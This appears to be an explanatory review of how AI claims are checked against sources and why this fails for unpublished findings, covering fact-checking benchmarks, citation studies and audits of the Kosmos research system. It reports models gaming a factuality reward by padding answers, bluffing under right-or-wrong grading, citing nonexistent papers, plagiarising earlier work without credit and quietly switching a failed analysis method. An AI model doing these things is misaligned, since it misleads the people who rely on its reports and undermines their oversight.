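# Limits of Retrieval for Verifying AI Claims Beyond the Published Record

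## How does checking a claim against sources work, and what does it assume?

Retrieval-based verification means checking a claim by searching for documents and judging whether they support or contradict it. It is the usual way to check what a language model has written, whether a person or a second model does the reading. The documents come from the published record, meaning everything a checker could in principle find and read, such as papers, books, data, news and web pages. This is enough for many claims. But AI systems now also write proofs, report experiments, make forecasts and describe data that only their developers hold, and there may be no published document to check such claims against.

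### One claim, step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Rodney King riots, which began in April 1992, took place in the most populous county in the USA." The second half of that sentence is a test claim from *FEVER* (2018), a dataset by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues that much later work in automated fact-checking builds on.

The checker first splits the sentence into a statement about the date and a statement about the place, because one could be true and the other false. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news answers, sets four conditions for a statement worth checking: it must make sense on its own, be specific enough to check, contain a single assertion, and keep the meaning of the original answer. The last condition is easy to break. Removing "in the USA" from the riots claim, for example, broadens it to counties anywhere in the world, which requires different evidence. Automatic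 tools such as FActScore and VeriScore work in the same order. They split an answer into small claims, look each one up in a fixed collection or on Google, and judge it against the retrieved paragraphs. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) applied both tools to scientific text.

The system then searches for relevant passages. The simplest kind of search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. A newer kind turns the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then ranks passages by how close their lists are to the claim's. Many systems combine the two. The statement about the place needs evidence from two Wikipedia articles, because the article on the riots places them in Los Angeles County, but only the article on the county includes the fact that it is the country's most populous. About one in six FEVER claims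 requires combining several sentences in this way.

A search returns too much to read, so the system selects a few passages and gives them to a judge, which may be a person or a language model. The judge reads the statement and the passages and gives a verdict. For both halves of the riots sentence, the verdict is "supported". If the chatbot had written "April 1993", the verdict would be "refuted". If it had written that the riots were the costliest in American history, the verdict would be "insufficient evidence", because the opening sentences of the same two articles neither support nor refute that claim.

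The line between "refuted" and "insufficient" is partly a convention. Thorne and colleagues asked their annotators to be cautious. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. *LLMpedia* (2026) applies a stricter version of this rule and never counts a lack of evidence in the sources as refutation. One prompt in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) does the opposite and allows a verdict of "refute" when a thorough search finds no support. Which rule is better depends on what a missing source implies, which varies with the claim.

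### From FEVER to models that cite their evidence

The FEVER dataset contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of them by negating them, swapping a name or making them more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim supported, refuted or "not enough info". The third label meant that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim, though it might be easy to settle from another source. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built retrieved documents, selected sentences and then judged the claim. It got 31.87% of claims right when it also had to produce the correct evidence and 50.91% when only the label counted, compared with about a third for guessing.

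Three years later, OpenAI had the model that made the claim also find the evidence. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search, follow links, scroll and quote in a text-only browser, and then to write an answer from the quotes it had collected. The quotes were meant to make answers easier to rate, since raters could check an answer against them and skip what the paper calls the "difficult and subjective process of independent research". Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

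Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of training rewards a model for references that raters find convincing, even when they are a one-sided selection of the evidence. To counter this, they suggested debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides. They also noted that citations make an answer look more authoritative than it may be, and that some sources are bad. When asked whether a wish made in a dream comes true, WebGPT relied on a page it had found and answered that the power of thought can make it so.

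*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that supported each answer with a quotation. A constraint on the model's output guaranteed that the quotation matched the source word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. The best version passed both tests 80% of the time on a filtered set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions asking for an explanation. When the system could decline the third of questions where its score was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

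On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a line about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

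Some of that gap comes from unclear instructions. The raters' comments suggest they knew that these answers were not literally true, and clearer guidance might have changed their marks. The rest is harder to fix. Menick and colleagues point out that a false answer can have a supporting quote when the true answer has none. Hardly anyone writes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, for example. The myth that people use only a tenth of their brains caused no such trouble, because debunking articles exist.

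### How well it works now

Checking a claim against sources works well for recently reported facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on fresh news questions over 14 days and found a mean accuracy of 88.1%, with the top four models above 90%.

Citations are less reliable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited research reports and then opened the links. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences that cited them. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the software assigned a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the link may not have been meant to cover. It is harder to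 explain away the drop in support as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even when a model's quotes don't fully support a claim, the rest of the text it read may. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1% after a second model searched the sections Opus had read for evidence its quotes had left out.

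None of these figures separates a failure to find evidence from a failure to read it correctly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. About two thirds of its 293 claims came from FEVER and its more adversarial successor, FEVER 2.0. The rest came from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. A single small open model, with 9 billion parameters, judged every claim. The team then checked whether the annotators' evidence was in the collection being searched, appeared in the search results, was included in the packet, and was used in the verdict.

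They ran everything under two conditions. In the easy one, the model searched tiny collections that held little besides the evidence the annotators had used. In the hard one, it searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, a large archive of web pages for each claim.

| Basic single search | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tiny collections | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
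| Accuracy, full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |

In the tiny collections, all the evidence reached the judge for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong, and in 56 of the 62 cases the complete evidence was in the packet. For the FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, retrieval returned the sentence that refutes it. The judge concluded "refuted" in its written reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it. Such rules are meant to stop a system from asserting what it cannot back up, but they lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six points. One rule, meant for claims about who said what, was triggered by "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb.

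With the full collections, the losses on Wikipedia claims were almost entirely on those whose correct label was "not enough information". The system got 6 of 34 of these right on FEVER, down from 24, and 8 of 31 on FEVER 2.0, down from 25. Nearly all the errors were confident verdicts for or against the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether any of these verdicts were justified, so wrong labels could account for part of the drop. The drop is still worrying for anyone who wants to check claims that have no source, because "insufficient evidence" is the only correct verdict for them. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the basic version, but the study could not detect any gain.

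This was a small model tested on closed collections, and the team had used the same claims while developing the system. A stronger model only partly solves the problem. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims. It scored 87.3% with the human fact-checkers' evidence, 81.0% with no evidence, and 38.1% with passages from a crude word-matching search, so irrelevant passages were far worse than none. The 81% is less impressive if the sample contained mostly false claims. In the 300 AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used for *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, answering "refuted" every time would score 66%. That study also compared a 9-billion-parameter judge with a 27-billion-parameter one from the same family. The smaller judge got more claims right, 186 against 156, because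 the larger one declined to decide more often. When the team removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims, the various systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct from memory, but the passages did not support them.

### Somebody has to have written it down

Checking a claim against sources assumes that someone has already established the fact and written it down. This assumption is easy to miss because it usually holds. To check where the riots happened, the checker looks for a record from someone who found out. The test sets are built on the same assumption. FEVER's claims began as Wikipedia sentences, and AVeriTeC's come from organisations whose staff had already investigated them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) makes the related criticism that the main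 benchmarks share "a clean and complete evidence environment". High scores on them are a good sign for checking recorded facts, but little evidence of how well a checker handles unrecorded ones.

When a search finds nothing, the source may not exist, or the checker may have missed it. Misses are common. In the full-collection runs, the basic system made 90 errors on claims that had evidence. For 37 of them, a page that the fact-checkers had cited was missing from the archive, and for another 28 the evidence was in the collection but the search did not find it. DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already ruled on. The rulings were on the web, yet web search brought only moderate gains. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026)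 warns that failing to retrieve a scientific paper does not show that no such paper exists.

The second explanation is that the claim is unrecorded, meaning that no document in the published record states or contradicts it. The judge cannot distinguish this from a missed source, because the packet contains nothing useful in either case. A better search engine or a bigger archive can turn up a missed source, but neither helps with an unrecorded claim.

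### Four kinds of claim that may have no source

A research-level claim is one that a specialist can settle only by doing some work. Menick and colleagues give a small example, the claim that "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". Probably no page contains that sentence, but a programmer with a copy of Wikipedia could check it by counting the articles. Testing whether one catalyst outperforms another at low temperature might take a chemist months.

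A novel claim is one that nobody has published before. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes a case from AI-Scientist-v2, a system that automates research. In work on neural networks for solving physical equations, the system asserted that earlier methods had never separately tested whether one ingredient was sufficient. If that is right, no earlier paper contains the answer.

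"Arctic sea ice will reach a record low next September" is a predictive claim. People may write about it at length, but no document can record the outcome yet. A proprietary claim is one whose evidence exists but is secret. An example is the claim that a company trained its model on none of the questions in a public exam, which only the company can check.

The four groups overlap. A chipmaker's forecast of its own output, based on factory data, is both predictive and proprietary, and most novel claims are also research-level. Claims leave these groups over time, when a forecast's date arrives, other laboratories repeat an experiment or a company publishes its data.

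Someone still has to decide whether to accept such a claim. This overseer may be a person, a group or a weaker AI system. For an ordinary claim, the overseer can rely on the knowledge of whoever wrote the source. Without a source, the system making the claim may understand the matter better than anyone available to check it. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems that may know or do more than their overseers, though its meaning has shifted a little. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making limited human supervision go far enough in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, applied it to systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant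 to the task at hand". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for techniques that let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

Bowman and colleagues also proposed a way to study the problem early, using tasks that specialists can do but that unaided participants and current AI systems cannot. In their experiment, people who discussed a question with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. The researchers could measure this because specialists had supplied an answer key, which an overseer checking an unrecorded claim does not have.

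## What does it mean when no source can be found?

Failing to find a source is itself evidence, and its strength depends on how likely it is that someone would have written the claim down if it were true. In the essay *Absence of Evidence*, Allen Downey explains that an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and counts against the hypothesis if it is less likely. Downey uses unicorns as an example. People have explored most of the world's land, so the lack of a specimen is strong evidence against unicorns.

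### How much an empty search should count

Bayes' theorem turns this rule into a calculation. If "no source" means that a search finds no document supporting the claim, then

posterior odds = prior odds × P(no source | true) / P(no source | false)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true has odds of 1. The prior odds are the overseer's odds before the search, and the posterior odds are the odds the overseer should hold after it. An empty search greatly lowers the odds when the fraction is close to 0 and barely changes them when it is close to 1.

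The table applies the formula to a textbook claim, such as the melting point of a common metal, and to a new finding. Both start from even odds, and all the figures are illustrative.

| | Textbook claim | New finding | Textbook claim, poor search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no source if true | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.525 |
| Chance of no source if false | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ratio | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
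| Probability of truth after an empty search | about 5% | about 49% | about 35% |

Almost any true textbook claim has a source, so failing to find one is strong evidence that the claim is false. The overseer learns almost nothing from failing to find a source for a new finding, because new findings usually have no source whether they are true or false. The last column shows the result for the textbook claim if the search misses half of the existing sources. Finding nothing is then still evidence against the claim, but much weaker evidence.

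When a search turns up no source for a new finding, the overseer's confidence in it depends almost entirely on their prior. If only one in ten of a system's new findings holds up, the next one still has about a 10% chance of holding up after an empty search.

*LLMpedia* provides some data on how much harder claims are to check when their subjects are more obscure. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with one on the engineer Vannevar Bush and following links to more obscure subjects. A second model then compared claims from a sample of the articles with Wikipedia. For subjects one link from Bush, Wikipedia could neither confirm nor contradict 4% of the claims. At six links, the figure was 43%, even counting only subjects that had a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia contradicted no more than 2% of the claims at any distance.

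*LLMpedia* concludes that the model makes no more errors on obscure subjects and that only the coverage gets worse. The figures can't quite establish that, because a thin article contains fewer sentences that could contradict a false claim. An invented detail about a village school would be labeled "insufficient", just as a true one would.

### A rule against reading silence as refutation

The prompt for *LLMpedia*'s judge model uses the example of a school to explain that a text doesn't refute a claim by failing to mention it. If the claim is that the school opened in 1920, a text giving the year as 1850 refutes it, but a text that mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art is insufficient. As a safeguard, the software looks for phrases such as "does not mention" in the judge's explanations and changes those verdicts from "refuted" to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of the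 verdicts.

A human annotator still disagreed with the judge most often about refutations, agreeing with 82% of the "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia, compared with 88% of the "supported" and 94% of the "insufficient" ones. It is sometimes hard to decide whether a text contradicts a claim or just leaves it out.

The prompt justifies its rule with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Downey rejects outright. The rule and Downey's argument are compatible if the verdict describes the documents and the likelihood calculation describes what to believe. If a long biography of Vannevar Bush lists his awards without a Nobel Prize, the claim that he won one gets "insufficient" under the rule, but a sensible reader would conclude that he didn't. For an unpublished laboratory result, the verdict is much closer to what a sensible reader would believe. The rule therefore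 suits claims about unrecorded matters but is too cautious for claims about well-documented subjects.

### What fact-checkers do when nothing contradicts a claim

Professional fact-checkers face this problem regularly, since false stories tend to spread when reliable information is scarce. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how fact-checkers handle it. They started with 100 claims that PolitiFact and Snopes had rated false or mostly false, and dropped 25 that depended on things like recognising a doctored image or a scam page. For the remaining 75, they read the full fact-checking article and identified the main way it refuted the claim.

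| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that directly contradicts it | 20 | 26.7% |
| Evidence against the claimant's own source or reasoning | 35 | 46.7% |
| Tracing it to a source with no credibility, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| No trusted evidence supports it | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1.3% |

In 49 of the 75 cases (65.3%), the refutation depended on knowing where the claimant had got the idea. One of the paper's examples is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before the fact-check, no document stated that vaccine production would spare sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one. The fact-checkers instead traced the claim to the assumption that the vaccines use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and refuted it by showing that this assumption was false.

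A retrieval system will struggle to do the same. A page about vaccine ingredients does not mention killing sharks, and it becomes useful only once the checker knows that the claim rests on squalene. Glockner and colleagues describe this as circular, because a system that works from the wording alone would have to establish that the claim is false before it could recognise the document that refutes it. The checker therefore needs context, such as the original post and whatever it linked to. When the claim comes from an AI system, the overseer can at least ask for its data and reasoning, and can often check parts of a new claim even when the whole has no source.

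Showing that someone's reasoning is bad does not show that their conclusion is false, though. This matters little for the shark story, since there was no other reason to believe it, but it matters more for a scientific conjecture, which may be right even if the first argument for it fails. Glockner and colleagues also looked only at false claims that two American organisations had chosen to investigate, so their percentages don't show how true claims without sources would fare.

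### Sources that appear after the verdict

Once fact-checkers publish an article about a claim, the claim has a source, and anyone who later tests a program on it may accidentally include the answer in the evidence. Glockner and colleagues found such leaks in MultiFC, a large collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with search results attached. For 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims, the results included a fact-checking article or a page discussing the verdict. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on this material. On PolitiFact claims, it scored 59.3 out of 100 where the evidence contained leaks and 25.9 where their filter had found none. None of the ten real-world claim datasets they surveyed had evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks.

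BERT's scores are now out of date, and the leaks are smaller in at least some datasets. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) used AVeriTeC, whose builders had tried to keep fact-checking articles out. They dated as many of its web pages as they could and gave the claims to Qwen3-14B, an open model. It got 78.2% right using only pages from before the claim and 84.4% using all the pages. The gap was 9.0 points for claims where they had found no earlier evidence and 3.1 points for the others. There was no gap on a second dataset, which contained few later pages.

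No datable earlier evidence was found for 54% of the AVeriTeC claims. That figure overstates how often no earlier evidence existed, because many pages had no recoverable date. Even so, a checker working on the day a claim appears will often have much less to read than a checker in a benchmark.

Some researchers still use the later article on purpose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* treats it as the correct evidence after a model has removed every sentence that gives away the verdict, leaving the investigation that led to it. Using old fact-checks is fine for everyday debunking. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that this strategy is highly effective because misleading claims often repeat, although researchers regard it as "cheating". It can't help with a claim that is appearing for the first time.

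### Rejecting discoveries and accepting inventions

An overseer who finds no source for a claim can err by rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one. Suppose an AI system reports 100 new findings, of which 20 are true. An overseer who rejects every finding without a source loses the 20 true ones, while one who accepts every finding that no source contradicts accepts 80 false ones. The overseer can avoid both mistakes for a while by answering "insufficient evidence", but eventually someone has to decide whether to act on the finding. If accepting a false finding does four times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the overseer should accept only findings that are at least 80% likely to be true. Failing to find a source will rarely move a new finding's probability across that threshold.

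Platforms have treated unproven claims as false at scale. Lu and Setiawan recall that in April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts repeating it. In May 2021 it allowed them again because the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. The claim was still unproven, but calling it false had been too strong.

Models can have the same tendency. Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B to judge AVeriTeC claims from memory, then replaced the names in each claim with placeholders and asked again. The share of true claims it labelled correctly fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it rated the claim that Russia had developed a new COVID-19 vaccine as certainly true, but as certainly false once the names were replaced. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, roughly what it would have scored by answering "false" every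 time.

The test exaggerates the problem, because removing the names also makes a claim harder to judge and the model had to choose between true and false. But GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text predates nearly all the claims, moved towards "true" without the names. This suggests that Qwen3-14B had been relying on memorized text and defaulted to "false" without it. It may do the same with a new finding, which is also missing from its training data.

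The opposite mistake, accepting a claim without adequate evidence, is better studied. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) took claims that three small models had classified correctly, deleted a phrase or sentence from the evidence, and asked people whether the remaining text was still enough. For example, the evidence no longer contradicts the claim that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001 if the year is deleted from the true release date. The models detected a missing date in 63% of the cases where it mattered, but a missing adverb in only 21%. In a sample of 1,000 cases where all three models rated the remaining evidence sufficient, people disagreed in 430. When all three rated it insufficient, people agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases.

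These were models of BERT's generation. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher version of the test on newer but still fairly small models in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Each model judged a claim and cited the sentences it had used. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. On FEVER, after one round, GPT-4o-mini still gave the original correct verdict 45% as often as it had before any deletions. After four rounds, it did so 22% as often. Some of these repeated verdicts are legitimate, since another sentence may support the same verdict, but that becomes less likely with every deletion.

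Training can largely fix this. Deng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without it. The correct answer to the second was "not enough information". After one deletion, the trained model kept its verdict only 1% as often as before. Ordinary training on complete evidence had raised that figure from 56% to 89%, even though the resulting model got 96% of FEVER claims right. The paired training barely lowered accuracy on FEVER, but on a set of climate claims accuracy was 75%, against 84% with ordinary training, possibly because the model withheld judgement too often.

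### Does rewarding sourced claims teach a model to repeat the record?

Developers can also use source checking in training by rewarding a model for statements that a search supports. This may teach the model to restate what people have already written. Suppose the reward is the share of claims in an answer that have a source. An answer with nine sourced claims and one true but unpublished finding scores 90%. Deleting the finding raises the score to 100%. Over many rounds of training, the model should learn to leave such findings out.

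In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried several versions of this reward on Llama 3.1. They used VeriScore, a claim-checking tool, to count the supported claims in each answer, and GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward during training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
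|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding support alone made the answers more accurate but less useful, and adding a reward for detail made this worse. The model had learned to add general facts that were easy to support but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance fixed most of the problem. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) similarly discourages padding by rewarding each part of an answer only if it is both necessary and factually correct.

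These results support part of the worry, since the model drifted towards safe, recorded facts when nothing else in the reward counteracted this. But Chen and colleagues used factual questions and did not measure whether the model had become less likely to offer new ideas. Even with the relevance reward, the number of unsupported claims per answer fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8, and we can't tell from the study how many of the lost claims were true.

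Simply giving a model the literature may have a related effect. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), a system proposed scientific laws either from memory or with papers to read. The laws based on papers were generally rated less novel. The papers may have anchored the model to existing ideas, though another possible explanation given in the study is that models are good at producing new ideas from memory.

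One reply to the worry is to score only the claims that sources can settle. *LLMpedia* reports such a measure, which divides the number of supported claims by the total number supported or refuted. The answer with nine sourced claims and one new finding would then score 100% with or without the finding, so the measure gives the model no incentive to drop it. But the answer would also score 100% if fifty uncheckable inventions replaced the finding. VeriScore has a narrower exemption, because it extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. That should let a model offer a labeled conjecture without penalty, which seems better, provided that the model is honest about which statements are conjectures.

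Another reply is to let the model abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards bluffing, and proposes that test instructions specify how confident a model should be before it answers. For example, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. This removes the incentive to invent a claim that looks well sourced. But it does little to encourage discovery if the grader still relies on sources, because a true finding that the grader can't confirm earns no more than "I don't know".

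Developers can also reward a model for departing from the published record instead of matching it. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes training in which a model proposes a research idea, a search retrieves related papers, and the reward rises with the idea's distance from them in meaning. The only other part of the reward is for correct formatting. A nonsensical idea can be as far from the literature as a brilliant one, so developers who reward new findings also need a way to check whether they are true.

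## What can sources still show about a claim nobody has published?

A new finding relies on established facts, cited results and methods borrowed from other people's work. A search can check much of this, but not the new data or the conclusion.

### One finding in parts

Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal, spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing data and reading papers, and then writes reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system analysed genetic data on scarring of the heart muscle and concluded that having more of a protein called SOD2 in the blood may reduce scarring.

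The argument relies on Mendelian randomisation, which treats the roughly random inheritance of gene variants as a natural experiment. If people whose variants raise their SOD2 levels also have less scarring, differences in lifestyle are unlikely to explain the link.

| Part | In the SOD2 finding | Can a search test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A heart-scan measure called native T1 rises with scarring | Yes |
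| Cited result | A small RNA molecule, miR-222, binds to SOD2's RNA and regulates the protein | Yes |
| Method | Gene variants can stand in for a trial of SOD2 levels | Partly: papers set out the assumptions, but not whether they hold here |
| Data analysis | Higher SOD2 goes with lower T1 | No, someone has to rerun it |
| Conclusion | SOD2 in the blood may protect the heart | Only for conflicts with known results |

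A search on the premise finds that T1 also rises when the heart muscle swells with fluid, so a lower reading doesn't necessarily mean less scarring. Published work confirms the cited result that miR-222 binds to this region of SOD2's RNA. But Kosmos also proposed that one particular variant disrupts the binding site, and current databases predict no such site at that position. This weakens the proposed mechanism but doesn't affect the statistical result. An overseer who judged the finding as a single claim would have to accept or reject both.

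Researchers tested the statistical result by running their own analysis of the same data. They estimated an effect of −0.258, compared with Kosmos's −0.231. Each analysis flagged 32 proteins, 31 of which were the same. The close match makes a calculation error unlikely, but a flaw in the data would affect both analyses. One of Kosmos's planned tests had also failed because of clashing column names and missing values, and the system switched to another method instead of fixing it. Finding that failure requires reading the code, because a literature search would not reveal it.

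### Bad premises, false citations and conflicts

Checking premises is often the easiest way to catch a bad finding, because a false premise can undermine the finding before anyone looks at the new data. One Kosmos report stated that carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, has specialised roles at the cell membrane. A scientist who searched the literature found little support for this. Carnosine dissolves in water and also protects proteins elsewhere in the cell, so any argument that depended on a special role at the membrane would be doubtful.

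False citations are even easier to catch, since software can look up every reference in a database. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, report that up to 21% of the references in papers by some AI research systems were to papers that don't exist. Passing this test means little, though, because a working link often leads to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it, as Onweller and colleagues found.

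A search can also find published results that conflict with the new claim. If many independent experiments support the older result, the new claim is probably wrong. But some correct discoveries contradict what people expected. Kosmos analysed wiring data from eight brain reconstructions across five species and concluded that the number of connections per neuron follows a lognormal distribution, not the power law that a popular family of network models predicts. A checker that treated every conflict as a refutation would have rejected this conclusion. A human team had already reached it in a preprint, which Kosmos did not open during the run. An overseer should therefore examine both results when they conflict, and give more weight to the one with better evidence.

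### How often the parts were right

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists could read the report for context but did not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited. Some were synthesis statements, meaning conclusions that combine sources or data but appear in none of them. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the total.

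| Type of statement | What the scientists did | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce it from the dataset | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis | Judged whether it followed from the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. A Kosmos narrative makes about 25 claims, so at that rate about five would be wrong, and the wrong ones would more often be conclusions.

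With only 19 synthesis statements, a 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports. The synthesis figure measures something different from the other two, because the scientists had instructions to assume the context was correct, do no analysis of their own, and decide whether the statement was a reasonable inference, which can still be false. In one case, Kosmos found slightly more of one type of fat in the brains of cooled mice than in those of warm ones (31.0% against 30.0%) and inferred that the change could help protect the brain. The scientist rejected this inference because the difference was tiny and the untreated mice fell in between.

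Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) ran a tougher, outside audit in *When AI Does Science*, testing three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared each proposed gene or set of genes with thousands of random ones from the same data, reasoning that a real discovery should beat a random choice.

Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a tumour-suppressing protein. In the data the correlation was weakly negative, and 75.6% of random gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong. Another hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, might predict how breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than chance, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. The last hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return. The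 set ranked patients better than about 98% of random sets did, but the gap in risk it showed between patients was unremarkable.

Nusrat and Nusrat count this as one success, one failure and one uncertain result. The success and failure verdicts both seem too strong. The DNA-repair test had only four cell lines, so it shows that Kosmos had no good evidence for the claim, not that the claim is false. The support for CDO1 comes from the same dataset Kosmos used. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because it correlated well there, its high rank is expected, and only new data can settle whether the claim about it is true.

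The DNA-repair hypothesis also shows that a claim can lack support even when its premises are well established. Biologists have long known that DNA damage activates p53, so a search would find plenty of support for that premise. The hypothesis's new claim was that one measurement predicts the other across cell lines, and the data showed no evidence of this.

### Testing whether a claim is new

Whether a claim is new depends on the published record, so searching is the right way to test its novelty. An earlier paper that makes the same claim proves it isn't new, but if a search finds none, the searcher may have missed one.

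Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to read 50 AI-written research proposals and papers, assume they were plagiarised, and look for the originals. The experts traced 12 of the 50 (24%) to earlier work that the AI had copied or borrowed from heavily without credit, and the original authors confirmed it. The figure was 36% when it included cases where the original authors could not be reached. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that matched the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a published paper on measuring a model's uncertainty. Reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed the match, probably because they were asked to rate the idea's novelty and not to look for a source.

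The experts' instructions may have made them too suspicious, and in four cases the original authors lowered the similarity score by two points or more on a five-point scale. The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, and it used models from 2024. Its test of automatic detectors is still useful because it separates finding a source from recognising it. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Given a proposal and its original together, a model recognised about 89% of the copies. When models had to find the original through an academic search engine, GPT-4o caught 68.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it received.

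These rates show how much an empty search should count. Suppose that half of a system's apparently new ideas are already in print, and that a search catches 68.5% of those and never flags a new one by mistake. After an empty search, the chance that an idea is new is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.315) ≈ 76%

With the 51.3% detector, the figure is about 67%. Both figures are probably too high, because each copy in the test came from a single paper, while real proposals may mix several.

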